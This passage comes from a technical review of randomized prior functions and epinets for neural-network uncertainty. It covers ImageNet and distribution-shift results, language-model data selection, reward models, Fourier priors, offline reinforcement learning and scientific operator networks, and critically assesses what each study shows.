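4. At test time, run the ResNet once and the epinet for 1,000 draws of $z$, then average the resulting probabilities. For a joint prediction, treat each draw as an ensemble member.

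The index had 30 components. The prior combined a random copy of the trainable part with 30 small random convolutional networks, which took the image itself as input. Even with 1,000 draws of the index, the epinet accounted for less than half of the total computation.

Training improves joint predictions, even though the loss in step 3 scores one label at a time, because the trainable part has to fit the same labels alongside a different random function for each $z$, much as each member of an ensemble with random priors fits them alongside its own. Osband and colleagues proved that for linear models the result approaches the exact posterior as the index gets longer. The proof assumes noise on the labels, which they produce by giving each example a random direction and multiplying it by $z$. When the index is long, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the noise is nearly independent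 across examples. They left this noise out for ImageNet, where identical images almost always have the same label.

### ImageNet results

Osband and colleagues added epinets to ResNets with 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers and compared them with ensembles of up to 100 ResNet-50s. The epinets hardly changed the classification error or the marginal log-loss, but they had a far lower joint log-loss than the 100-member ensemble, with fewer parameters than two of its members. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

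A model could exploit the exact repeats in dyadic sampling, so the researchers also ran the ImageNet test with randomly cropped and flipped copies. Joint losses rose for every method but remained much lower for the epinets than for the others.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the fixed prior. Osband and colleagues call the design of the prior essential and found that performance fell quickly when its scale was too large, but they report no ImageNet result for an epinet without a fixed prior. Such an epinet would still give different outputs for different draws of $z$, because its trainable part starts from random weights and multiplies its output by $z$. On the Neural Testbed, a prior scale that was too small worsened joint predictions, but that benchmark favours random priors.

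The epinets also differed from the ImageNet ensembles in several ways. None of the ensembles had random priors, and an epinet's 1,000 draws of $z$ act like 1,000 members. Joint log-loss favours large ensembles, and the epinets' scores were still improving beyond 1,000 draws. Another method, designed for label noise that varies between images, has no fixed random function, yet its joint log-loss was close to that of the 100-member ensemble. Osband and colleagues point out that this method can be written as a kind of epinet. Some of the gain may therefore come from correlated variation that takes little compute to produce, whether or not a random prior supplies it.

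### The same epinets under distribution shift

In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested the trained ImageNet epinets on three harder sets of images. ImageNet-A contains photographs of familiar classes, selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. ImageNet-O contains objects from outside the 1,000 training classes. ImageNet-C contains distorted versions of ordinary test images, like those in the study by Ovadia and colleagues. Lu and colleagues again used ResNets with 50 to 200 layers and 1,000 draws of $z$, and compared the epinets with ensembles of up to 30 ResNet-50s. The table compares each epinet with its own base network.

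| Measure | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | Similar | Similar |
| Calibration error | Better | Slightly better |
| Marginal log-loss | Slightly better | No better |
| Joint log-loss | Far better | Far better |

The calibration error on ImageNet-A remains large despite the improvement. The epinets' accuracy was below 10%, while the average confidence of every model was between 34% and 42%. ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the epinets' ECE must have been at least 0.24. Even 34% is too high an average confidence for a classifier with accuracy below 10%. Lu and colleagues nevertheless call these confidence levels reasonable, because the models made wrong predictions with over 95% confidence on fewer than 5% of the images.

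The epinets' advantage over ensembles also comes partly from the choice of networks. Every ensemble member was a ResNet-50, and ImageNet-A was built from images that ResNet-50 misclassifies, whereas three of the four epinets used a deeper base network. On ImageNet-C, calibration got worse as the ensembles grew, the opposite of what Ovadia and colleagues had found. This is probably because averaging lowers confidence, and the training recipe for these ResNets had already lowered it by giving wrong classes a small share of each label. Temperature scaling tuned on ordinary images improved the ImageNet-C calibration of ensembles with more than three members but worsened that of ResNets and epinets, which supports this explanation. Lu and colleagues also tested only one trained copy of each model, so the slight gains in calibration could be due to chance.

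To test OOD detection, Lu and colleagues mixed ImageNet-O with ordinary images and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that are flagged. The epinets scored highest, followed by the ResNets and then the ensembles, but Lu and colleagues describe even the epinets as "not much better" than a random classifier. The ResNets and ensembles were more confident on the OOD images than on the ordinary ones. The epinets did slightly better, but their confidence still hardly separated the two groups.

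ImageNet-O is a hard test because it consists of images that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to a training class. The score, which is the highest class probability after averaging over $z$, was also poorly suited to judging a random prior because it depends only on marginal predictions. In the two-class example, the epinet lowers this score only from 0.574 to 0.564, even though its output varies with a standard deviation of 0.8. Mutual information, computed from the same 1,000 draws, would have used that variation. The trained models are public, so anyone could run the test with mutual information.

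Lu and colleagues' explanation is that the models need a stronger prior, meaning one that allows for inputs from outside the training distribution, not one with a larger scale. They suggest training on altered images or altering the features that the epinet receives. The frozen features may also be part of the problem. If the ResNet gives an unfamiliar object nearly the same features as a familiar class, the trainable part and the matching half of the prior will produce nearly the same outputs for both. Only the small random convolutional networks, which receive the raw pixels, could then make the draws disagree more about the unfamiliar object.

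### Choosing which text to label

Work on language models has mostly used epinets to decide what data to collect. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) added an epinet to BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters. The epinet included a fixed random prior with a scale of 1. At each step, the program took 40 unlabelled examples, requested labels for the four whose predicted probabilities varied most with $z$, and trained on those four. Across eight language-understanding tasks, this method needed about half the labels to match ordinary fine-tuning on the full training set.

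The benefit came from using the epinet to select training examples. When examples were selected at random, the epinet often did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and on the task studied most closely it did not significantly improve accuracy under standard supervised training. Selecting examples by the entropy of BERT's predictions did not match the result of training on the full dataset for that task, even after tuning, perhaps because this method favours ambiguous examples that teach the model little.

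Ensembles of ten models and dropout also saved many labels without a random prior, although they needed more computation. So the experiment is good evidence that epistemic uncertainty helps to select data, but weak evidence that this benefit comes from the fixed prior. Osband and colleagues did not measure calibration or OOD detection. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) uses the same design, including an untrained prior network, to select examples in languages with little labelled text.

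### An attempt to reduce false statements

Verma, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks*, hoped that an epinet would make a language model more truthful. They were encouraged by the result on ImageNet, where by their account the epinet had removed more than half of the ResNet's joint log-loss. They attached an epinet with a frozen random prior to Llama-2 7B (seven billion parameters) and trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They combined it with DoLa, an existing method that adjusts the model's predictions by comparing its later layers with its earlier ones. The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.

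| Model | One correct option | Several correct options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.285 | 0.434 |
| Llama-2 with DoLa | 0.312 | 0.621 |
| With DoLa and epinet, 1 pass over the data | 0.313 | 0.611 |
| With DoLa and epinet, 50 passes | 0.251 | 0.481 |
| With DoLa and epinet, 100 passes | 0.273 | 0.385 |

The epinet made little difference after one pass through the training data, and further training made the results worse. Verma and colleagues blame overfitting, which is very plausible. Their epinet had about 22 million parameters and trained on only 67,000 tokens from 600 passages. They also considered training complete once the loss settled below 0.1, which corresponds to a typical probability of 90% for the correct next token. Ordinary text is not that predictable, so the epinet must have memorised much of its training text.

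The experiment therefore provides little evidence about random priors. Verma and colleagues also used the epinet to change the model's answers, though a more natural use would be to flag answers on which the draws disagree. They set out to improve calibration but report only accuracy.

### Reward models

The most ambitious recent uses are in reward models. Developers often improve a language model by asking raters which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. Labels are expensive, so it is better to ask raters about pairs where their answer would be informative.

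Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, put an ensemble of ten small networks, or heads, on top of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. Each head scores responses using the language model's final-layer features. Dwaracherla and colleagues penalised each head for moving away from its own random starting weights, a form of anchoring, rather than adding fixed random functions.

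Their best strategy picks two heads at random and asks the rater to compare each head's highest-scoring response. It matched the result of 30,000 ordinary queries with roughly a tenth as many. The rater was itself a reward model, built on the larger Gemini Pro. After 40,000 queries, the ten heads had about the same marginal log-loss as a single head and a much lower joint log-loss, as in the image experiments. However, Dwaracherla and colleagues did not compare them with ten unpenalised heads, so the improvement could come simply from using an ensemble. They did not report calibration error or OOD detection.

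Two years later, the same research group did use additive random functions, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They added 100 fixed random networks, each paired with a trainable one, to a reward model based on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma. These networks increased the number of parameters by less than 5%. For each prompt, the language model generates 16 responses, and the algorithm selects the pair whose preference probability varies most across the ensemble for the rater to judge. With fewer than 20,000 choices from a simulated rater, the method matched standard training on 200,000 choices.

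That tenfold saving comes from several changes combined. The standard method collects all its choices before training, whereas the new one updates the reward model and language model continually. Continual updating without any uncertainty estimate already did much better than the standard method, and choosing pairs by uncertainty improved it further. Asghari and colleagues did not report results for 100 trainable heads without random priors, or any measure of calibration or OOD detection. They projected a thousandfold saving at a million choices by extrapolating from fitted curves.

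One of their examples suggests why random functions might work well on pretrained features. Before the reward model was trained on any choices, they measured ensemble disagreement on pairs of responses to a question about sentiment. The ensemble disagreed least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most on "positive" and "Neutral". This disagreement came entirely from untrained heads and fixed random networks. Pretraining had presumably given the first two responses similar features, so each random function scored them similarly. A single example selected for illustration is weak evidence, but it shows how a random prior can make use of similarities already captured by the pretrained network.

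Building the random networks on the reward model's lower layers has a drawback. Training continues to adjust those layers, so the random networks receive different features for the same response over time. The functions of the text that they compute therefore change, even though their own weights stay fixed.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also adds a fixed random network to each head of a reward model, to stop the heads from converging on the same reward function. The reward model scores the individual steps of a solution and is built on InternVL3-8B, which handles both images and text. Each random network's output is multiplied by 10 and added to the trainable head's output, and the total is then mapped to between 0 and 1. If the trainable heads output zero, random outputs of 0.5 and −0.5 would become rewards of 0.993 and 0.007.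 This large weight lets the heads give nearly opposite rewards on unfamiliar steps, but the trainable parts also have to cancel large random contributions on familiar ones.

For calibration, the closest evidence comes from *RewardUQ* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, which compares four methods: an ensemble of heads penalised towards their random starting weights, an ensemble of small adapters that modify all the layers, dropout, and a Bayesian linear head. The researchers trained reward models on one set of preferences and tested them on another. They examined calibration in detail for two base models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and all four methods performed similarly on both, with an ECE below 0.1. No method was best throughout, and the size and prior training of the base model mattered most.

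Some of this similarity arises because the procedure first discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data. The comparison also checks whether the methods' confidence bounds contain the true preference rates, but it penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so an ensemble that greatly overstated its uncertainty would pass. A separate ranking score does reward confident correct answers.

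*RewardUQ* does not test additive random functions or OOD detection, so it cannot show whether the priors used by Asghari and colleagues improve calibration or OOD detection. The result for penalised starting weights may not extend to these priors, since *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* reports that the choice of fixed function affects the calibration of epinet-style networks. That finding comes from reinforcement learning, however, not from large pretrained models.

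## Which random functions work, and at what scale?

Random priors keep an ensemble uncertain about an unfamiliar input only if the training points leave the random function undetermined there for the network that has to cancel it, or copy it in prior fitting. If that network can infer the function's value at the new input from its values at the training inputs, the ensemble members agree there and the copying error is zero, however far the input lies from the data.

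### Two points can be enough

The simplest example is a random straight line, $p(x) = a + bx$. Suppose there are two training points, at $x = 0$ and $x = 4$, both with the label 0. If one ensemble member's random line is $1 + 0.5x$, its trainable network has to output −1 at $x = 0$ and −3 at $x = 4$. If the network connects these values with a straight line, it outputs $-1 - 0.5x$ everywhere, and the member predicts zero everywhere. The same can happen to a member whose random line is $-2 + x$. When every member cancels its line this way, the ensemble has no uncertainty at any input, however large the random slopes and intercepts are. With $d$ input variables, $d+1$ suitably placed points determine a linear function, so 18 points would be enough for a simulated robot with a 17-dimensional state.

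This certainty would be justified if the user knew the true function was a straight line, but few people who add a random network to an ensemble intend to assume that.

A function that varies over short distances is harder to determine. The table gives the posterior variance at three new inputs, after noise-free observations at 0 and 4, for straight lines and for random functions from Gaussian processes. The Gaussian processes have a prior variance of 1 and the squared exponential kernel $k(x,x') = \exp(-|x-x'|^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ is the length scale.

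| Random function | At 0.2 (close to a training point) | At 2 (middle of the gap) | At 8 (outside the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length scale 4 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Length scale 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Length scale 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A length scale of 4 leaves almost none of the prior uncertainty in the gap. A length scale of 0.1 leaves nearly all of it at an input only 0.2 from a training point, so an ensemble with this prior would assign high uncertainty to almost every new input, including new examples from the training distribution.

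The prior scale $\beta$ controls how much uncertainty there is but not where it appears, which depends on the length scale. Doubling $\beta$ multiplies every variance in the table by four, so the variance for the straight lines stays at zero. If $\beta$ is too small, the members hardly differ anywhere, and if it is too large, some of the random function remains after training as prediction error.

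### Random waves in place of random networks

Most work on random priors uses a randomly initialised ReLU network without asking what kind of function it computes. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone and colleagues plotted samples from such networks on a one-dimensional problem and found that they were close to straight lines over the whole range of inputs. Their replacement is a sum of $m$ random waves:

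$$g(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(\omega_i^\top x + b_i).$$

Each shift $b_i$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, and each frequency vector $\omega_i$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\ell$ in every direction. Over the random draws, the covariance between $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ exactly equals the kernel of the Gaussian processes in the table, and with many waves $g$ is nearly a draw from such a process. Halving $\ell$ doubles the typical frequency, so the function changes over half the distance. The experiments used 1,024 waves per random function.

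The test mentioned earlier, in which uncertainty collapsed between clusters, favours these Fourier priors. Diaz-Bone and colleagues drew the true function from a Gaussian process with length scale 1, the kind of process the Fourier priors approximate. They placed 150 noisy training points in three tight clusters on the interval from 0 to 10, and only the ensemble with Fourier priors stayed uncertain in the gaps.

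The test also shows that uncertainty estimates can be too small and still rank inputs correctly. On this task the ReLU priors had an AUROC of 0.995, against 0.997 for the Fourier priors. The little disagreement that remained in the gaps was enough to distinguish the gaps from the clusters. The collapse would therefore harm error bars more than OOD detection, at least in one dimension.

The evidence from real data comes from eight regression datasets in the UCI repository, a public collection often used for benchmarks. Diaz-Bone and colleagues sorted each dataset by one input variable and held out the middle third as OOD data. They repeated this ten times per dataset, going through the input variables in turn. The table gives the AUROC for each method and, in the last row, the average correlation between uncertainty and the size of the prediction error.

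| Dataset | Bootstrapped ensemble | ReLU prior | Fourier prior, ℓ = 0.5 | Fourier prior, ℓ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.762 | 0.869 | 0.884 | 0.924 |
| Energy | 0.896 | 0.816 | 0.856 | 0.847 |
| Kin8nm | 0.575 | 0.537 | 0.593 | 0.603 |
| Naval | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Protein | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.699 | 0.779 |
| Power | 0.557 | 0.608 | 0.802 | 0.907 |
| Wine | 0.532 | 0.621 | 0.625 | 0.720 |
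| Yacht | 0.922 | 0.907 | 0.956 | 0.976 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.802 | 0.844 |
| Mean error correlation | 0.304 | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.176 |

The Fourier priors detected the missing region better than the ReLU priors on every dataset except Naval, where both were perfect. On average, the ReLU priors were barely better than a bootstrapped ensemble with no prior. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tried several sizes of ReLU network and reported one selected from that comparison, so this is some of the clearest evidence that the choice of random function matters for OOD detection.

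Three details of the experiment limit the result. The AUROC includes only OOD points that the model predicted badly, with errors above the 90th percentile of its errors on familiar data, which makes a high score easier to reach than on a standard test. The network that cancels each random function has the same architecture as that function, so changing the function also changed the network. The length scale of 0.25 was the best of five candidates on the same data reported in the table, although 0.5 would also have beaten the ReLU priors.

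In the last row, the bootstrapped ensemble is clearly ahead. There, a separate network made the predictions, and the networks that cancelled the random functions never trained on the labels, so their uncertainty could reflect where the inputs lie but not which labels are hard to predict. The bootstrapped ensemble's disagreement depends on both. Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe the Fourier priors as better calibrated, but neither the AUROC nor this correlation measures how often the true value falls within the error bars.

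### How the prior leaks into value estimates

In reinforcement learning, a random prior creates a further difficulty, because the random function $g$ appears on both sides of a value network's loss. Collecting the random terms with the reward $r$ gives

$$\big(\tilde r + \gamma f(s',a') - f(s,a)\big)^2, \qquad \tilde r = r + \gamma\, g(s',a') - g(s,a),$$

where $f$ is the trainable network. Training therefore proceeds as if the reward were $\tilde r$. If the true reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $g$ rises from −0.5 to 1.2 between two steps, the apparent reward is 1.69.

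This would do no harm if learning were exact, because $f$ would equal the true value minus $g$ and the sum would be correct. Real networks learn only approximately, and each error enters the targets for other states. Short length scales make this worse. If consecutive states are 0.5 apart, the random part of the apparent reward has a variance of 0.78 when $\ell = 0.5$ and 0.01 when $\ell = 5$. A rapidly varying prior that works well for regression may therefore still make value estimates inaccurate.

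The remedy in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* is to write the value as $b + c + g + u$, where $b$, $c$ and $u$ are separate trainable networks, each with its own squared-error loss:

- $b(s,a)$ trains towards $r + \gamma\, b(s',a')$, the ordinary target without any random terms.
- $c(s,a)$ trains towards $-g(s,a)$, so $c + g$ is close to zero for familiar actions and larger for unfamiliar ones.
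- $u(s,a)$ trains towards $\gamma\,(c + g + u)(s',a')$, which carries the remaining uncertainty back to earlier states.

Suppose state A leads to B and B leads to C, where the policy would take an untried action with $c + g = 0.8$. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and nothing else is uncertain, $u$ is 0.72 at B and 0.65 at A. The agent is uncertain about A because A eventually leads to C, but the reward estimate $b$ contains no random terms.

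Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this on the task of swinging up a pole attached to a cart. They froze a partly trained policy, trained only the value networks, and compared the estimates with the average returns of 16 simulated runs. They treated the third of test states that the policy visited most as familiar and the third it visited least as OOD. At the length scales they tried, from 0.5 to 10, both AUROC and the correlation between uncertainty and error were higher with the separate losses than with the joint loss. They present these results as curves without exact figures. With the joint loss, uncertainty was almost the same at common and rare states. On a simulated running cheetah, the separate losses improved both measures only for length scales of 2.5 or more.

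For exploration, they later replaced $c + g$ with its absolute value in the target for $u$, so that positive and negative remainders could not cancel. This worked better, but it turned the estimate into a novelty bonus much like the one in random network distillation, and the estimate no longer represents a set of plausible value functions.

### When distance is a poor measure of similarity

The best length scale varied widely between tasks. In exploration experiments with candidates from 1 to 7.5, it was 1 for a two-dimensional maze and 7.5 for the cheetah, whose state has 17 dimensions. Part of the reason may be that distances grow with the number of dimensions. If every coordinate is independent with a variance of 1, the average squared distance between two random states is 4 in two dimensions and 34 in 17. With $\ell = 1$, the kernel at those distances is 0.14 and 0.00000004. In 17 dimensions,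 the random function's values at a typical pair of states would therefore be almost uncorrelated, and cancelling the function at one state would not help at the other. But dimension can't be the whole explanation, since a length scale of 1 also worked best for a 27-dimensional robot-arm task.

In a third exploration task, each state had its own input coordinate, so every pair of states was equally far apart. Changing the length scale made almost no difference, and neither did replacing the Fourier prior with another random function.

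Euclidean distance can be a very poor measure of how similar two images are. Shifting a 32 by 32 checkerboard of alternating black and white pixels (values 0 and 1) one pixel to the side flips every pixel, so the shifted image is at a distance of 32 from the original, the maximum possible. A grey square with every pixel at 0.5 is only 16 away. With a Fourier prior on raw pixels, the grey square would count as more familiar than the shifted checkerboard.

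Diaz-Bone and colleagues recommend these priors only where distance is a meaningful measure of similarity, and all their experiments use low-dimensional data or the positions and speeds of simulated objects. For images, an obvious alternative is to apply the random waves to a trained network's features, but the waves can then detect only differences that those features preserve. The ImageNet results for epinets suggest that this may not be enough.

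### The dispute over offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning reverses the purpose of an exploration bonus. The agent cannot try actions out, so it should avoid those its recorded data do not cover. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) proposed subtracting the bonus from the estimated value of the next action instead of adding it to the reward. Random network distillation, the natural choice of bonus, failed their preliminary test.

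In that test, they trained a predictor to copy a random network on the states and actions recorded from a simulated walking robot. They then replaced the recorded actions with random ones, actions from other states, or noisy versions of the originals. The predictor's error was nearly the same for recorded and altered actions. An autoencoder's reconstruction error separated the two much better, so they used that instead. They suggested that random networks extract useful features from images but not from the short lists of numbers that describe a robot's state and action.

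Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues repeated the test on the same robot's data in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) and got the opposite result. Their copying error separated recorded actions from altered ones about as well as the disagreement in an ensemble of 25 value networks. The only difference they could find in the earlier team's public code was that its predictor had two fewer layers than the random network. A predictor that is too small also makes errors on familiar actions, which hides the difference between them and unfamiliar ones. But the earlier paper doesn't list the settings behind its published figure, so this explanation is a guess.

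A good detector was not enough to train a good policy. When Nikulin and colleagues used the copying error as a penalty, the agent scored below CQL, a common baseline without an ensemble. To find out why, they removed the reward and trained the policy almost entirely to reduce the penalty. The policy should have learned to imitate the recorded actions, which have the lowest errors, but the penalty stayed high, and in some runs the policy moved further from those actions.

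The fault lay in the shape of the random function. A policy reduces the penalty by following its slope, and when the random network received the state and action as one long list, the slopes were noisy and pointed towards the recorded actions only from nearby. Nikulin and colleagues changed the random network so that only the action passes through it as input, while the state $s$ rescales and shifts the hidden units $h$:

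$$h \;\rightarrow\; \gamma(s)\odot h + \beta(s).$$

Here $\gamma(s)$ and $\beta(s)$ are vectors that a fixed random layer computes from the state, and $\odot$ denotes unit-by-unit multiplication. The slopes then pointed smoothly towards the right action from everywhere in a small example with two-dimensional actions. On the robot data, the policy could now imitate the recorded actions.

The predictor's design mattered too. With the same random network, average scores on six datasets ranged from 67.3 to 99.9 depending on how the predictor combined the state and the action. Both Burda and colleagues and Ciosek and colleagues had given their predictors extra layers. Nikulin and colleagues left these out because a larger predictor sometimes copied the random network on unfamiliar actions too, an example of the straight-line problem in a real application.

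The next table gives average scores on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data, where 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The last three rows are averages over ten runs, taken from *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024).

| Method | Walking and running | Ant in a maze |
|---|---|---|
| CQL, no ensemble | 73.6 | 50.6 |
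| RORL, ensemble of up to 20 | 85.7 | 65.2 |
| Copying error, four runs | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| Copying error, ten runs | 82.6 | 60.9 |
| ReBRAC, no random network | 81.2 | 76.8 |
| Copying several random networks | 86.0 | 76.0 |

The repair clearly works on the walking and running tasks, where one random network does about as well as an ensemble. The maze results are much less stable. On one of the six maze datasets, the four runs averaged 65.5 with a standard deviation of 35.7, and the overall maze average fell by almost 16 points in the later evaluation. ReBRAC, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, did about as well without estimating uncertainty.

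The variant in the last row trains the predictor on several random networks, picking one at random as the target each time an input comes up. This evens out the errors before training, when every input should look equally new. In a linear model, averaging over many random networks reduces the expected initial error by at most half, so the benefit is limited. Yang, Tao and colleagues also derive a second bonus that estimates how often each input has occurred, and in their tests the combined bonus tracked the true counts more closely than the plain copying error. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) instead trains the predictor on an expert's recorded behaviour and rewards the agent for transitions where the copying error is low.

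Nikulin and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by trying 11 values on each walking and running dataset and keeping the best, which ranged from 0.1 to 25. They found that a user would need to test at least five policies in the real environment to get satisfactory results, although offline learning is supposed to avoid such testing. Rezaeifar and colleagues had used one setting for all their walking and running tasks.

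### Small networks in science and engineering

Randomized priors have found steady use in scientific modelling, where data are expensive and networks are small. Yang, Kissas and Perdikaris (2022), in *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors*, applied them to operator networks, which learn to turn one function into another, such as the force on a system into its motion over time. An operator network multiplies the outputs of two smaller networks, one for the input function $u$ and one for the location $y$ of the prediction. Yang, Kissas and Perdikaris add a random function to each of them:

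$$\sum_i \big(b_i(u) + \beta B_i(u)\big)\big(t_i(y) + \beta T_i(y)\big),$$

where $B_i$ and $T_i$ are fixed and random. The purely random part of this product grows with $\beta^2$, so raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 makes it 100 times as large. On one test example, results changed little for $\beta$ near 1, while a value of 10 gave much wider error bars.

In the main numerical test, the network learned to integrate a function from 1,000 training pairs whose sizes varied by a factor of up to 10,000. The worst relative error on any test function depended on ensemble size.

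| Networks in the ensemble | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst error (%) | 26.9 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

A sixfold reduction in the worst error is valuable to an engineer, but the priors may not have caused it. Averaging many networks often reduces such errors without priors, and Yang, Kissas and Perdikaris did not test an ensemble without them. Their evidence on OOD detection is a single test function in a model of a chemical reaction, where the ensemble had its largest error, 5.5%, and was more uncertain than on the other functions. They describe the uncertainty as calibrated based on plots in which it rises with error, but they do not report how often the true solution fell within the error bars.

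Bhouri, Joly and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Bayesian optimization with high-dimensional outputs using randomized prior networks*, used the same kind of ensemble for Bayesian optimization, which fits a model to the experiments so far and uses its uncertainty to decide which design to try next. Their model predicts a detailed physical result, such as the flow around a rotor blade, and a known formula converts that result into the quantity to optimise. They report finding better designs than two leading Gaussian-process methods on tasks that include aligning an optical instrument and shaping rotor blades. Each member trained on a random 80% of the data with $\beta$ fixed at 1, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prior from that of the bootstrap or of using neural networks.

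Both papers cite Ciosek and colleagues' theorem as evidence that their uncertainty estimates are conservative. The theorem is about the error in copying a random network, so it does not apply to an ensemble that adds random functions to its predictions.

Parallel training greatly reduces the extra time that usually counts against ensembles. Bhouri and colleagues trained 128 small networks in parallel on one graphics processor in 14.3 seconds, about as long as a single network took. Training 512 of the larger operator networks took 24 times as long as training one.

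### Choosing the settings without OOD examples

A scale of $\beta = 1$ is a common default, but Osband and colleagues used 10 in their chain experiments, and the effect of a given value depends on the network's outputs and the labels. A sensible starting point is a $\beta$ that makes the untrained predictions vary about as much as the labels, although the earlier results on label scale show that this can cancel some of the intended extra uncertainty.

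Held-out data from the training distribution can show that a prior is too large or varies too quickly. If ensemble members still disagree strongly on this data after training, or if the error in copying the random function is almost as large as before training, the network has not learned to cancel or copy the function between the training points.

The same check can't detect a prior that is too smooth, since the straight lines would pass it perfectly. It also provides little information about the effect of $\beta$ away from the data. With a length scale of 1, doubling $\beta$ raises the variance near a training point from 0.04 to 0.16, which label noise could easily hide, but raises the variance in the gap from 0.96 to 3.84.

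One way around this is to create a gap in the training data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed the middle third of each UCI dataset to test their priors, and a user could do the same to choose one, then retrain on everything with the chosen settings. In regression, the labels in the gap show how large the errors really are there. If $e_i$ is the error on the $i$th held-out point and $v_i$ is the ensemble's variance there with $\beta = 1$, the Gaussian log-likelihood of $n$ points is highest at

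$$\beta^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{e_i^2}{v_i},$$

provided that label noise is negligible and that changing $\beta$ rescales the variance without moving the average prediction. Errors of 0.6, 1.5 and 0.9 with variances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give $\beta^2 = 3$, so $\beta$ should be about 1.7. Comparing the log-likelihood across several length scales, each with its own best $\beta$, would select the length scale as well.

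For a classifier, the user can instead leave out whole classes and choose the prior that best separates them from new examples of the remaining classes. This also works for prior fitting. A prior that suits one gap may not suit another, so the user should rotate which regions or classes are left out. The user should also repeat the selection when the dataset grows substantially, because the linear analysis by Dwaracherla and colleagues shows that the best scale can depend on the amount of data.

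Gaps of this kind resemble near-OOD inputs. A prior that detects a missing type of animal could still fail on house numbers, as the plain copying error did on SVHN. No split of the training data can show how an ensemble will respond to kinds of input absent from it.
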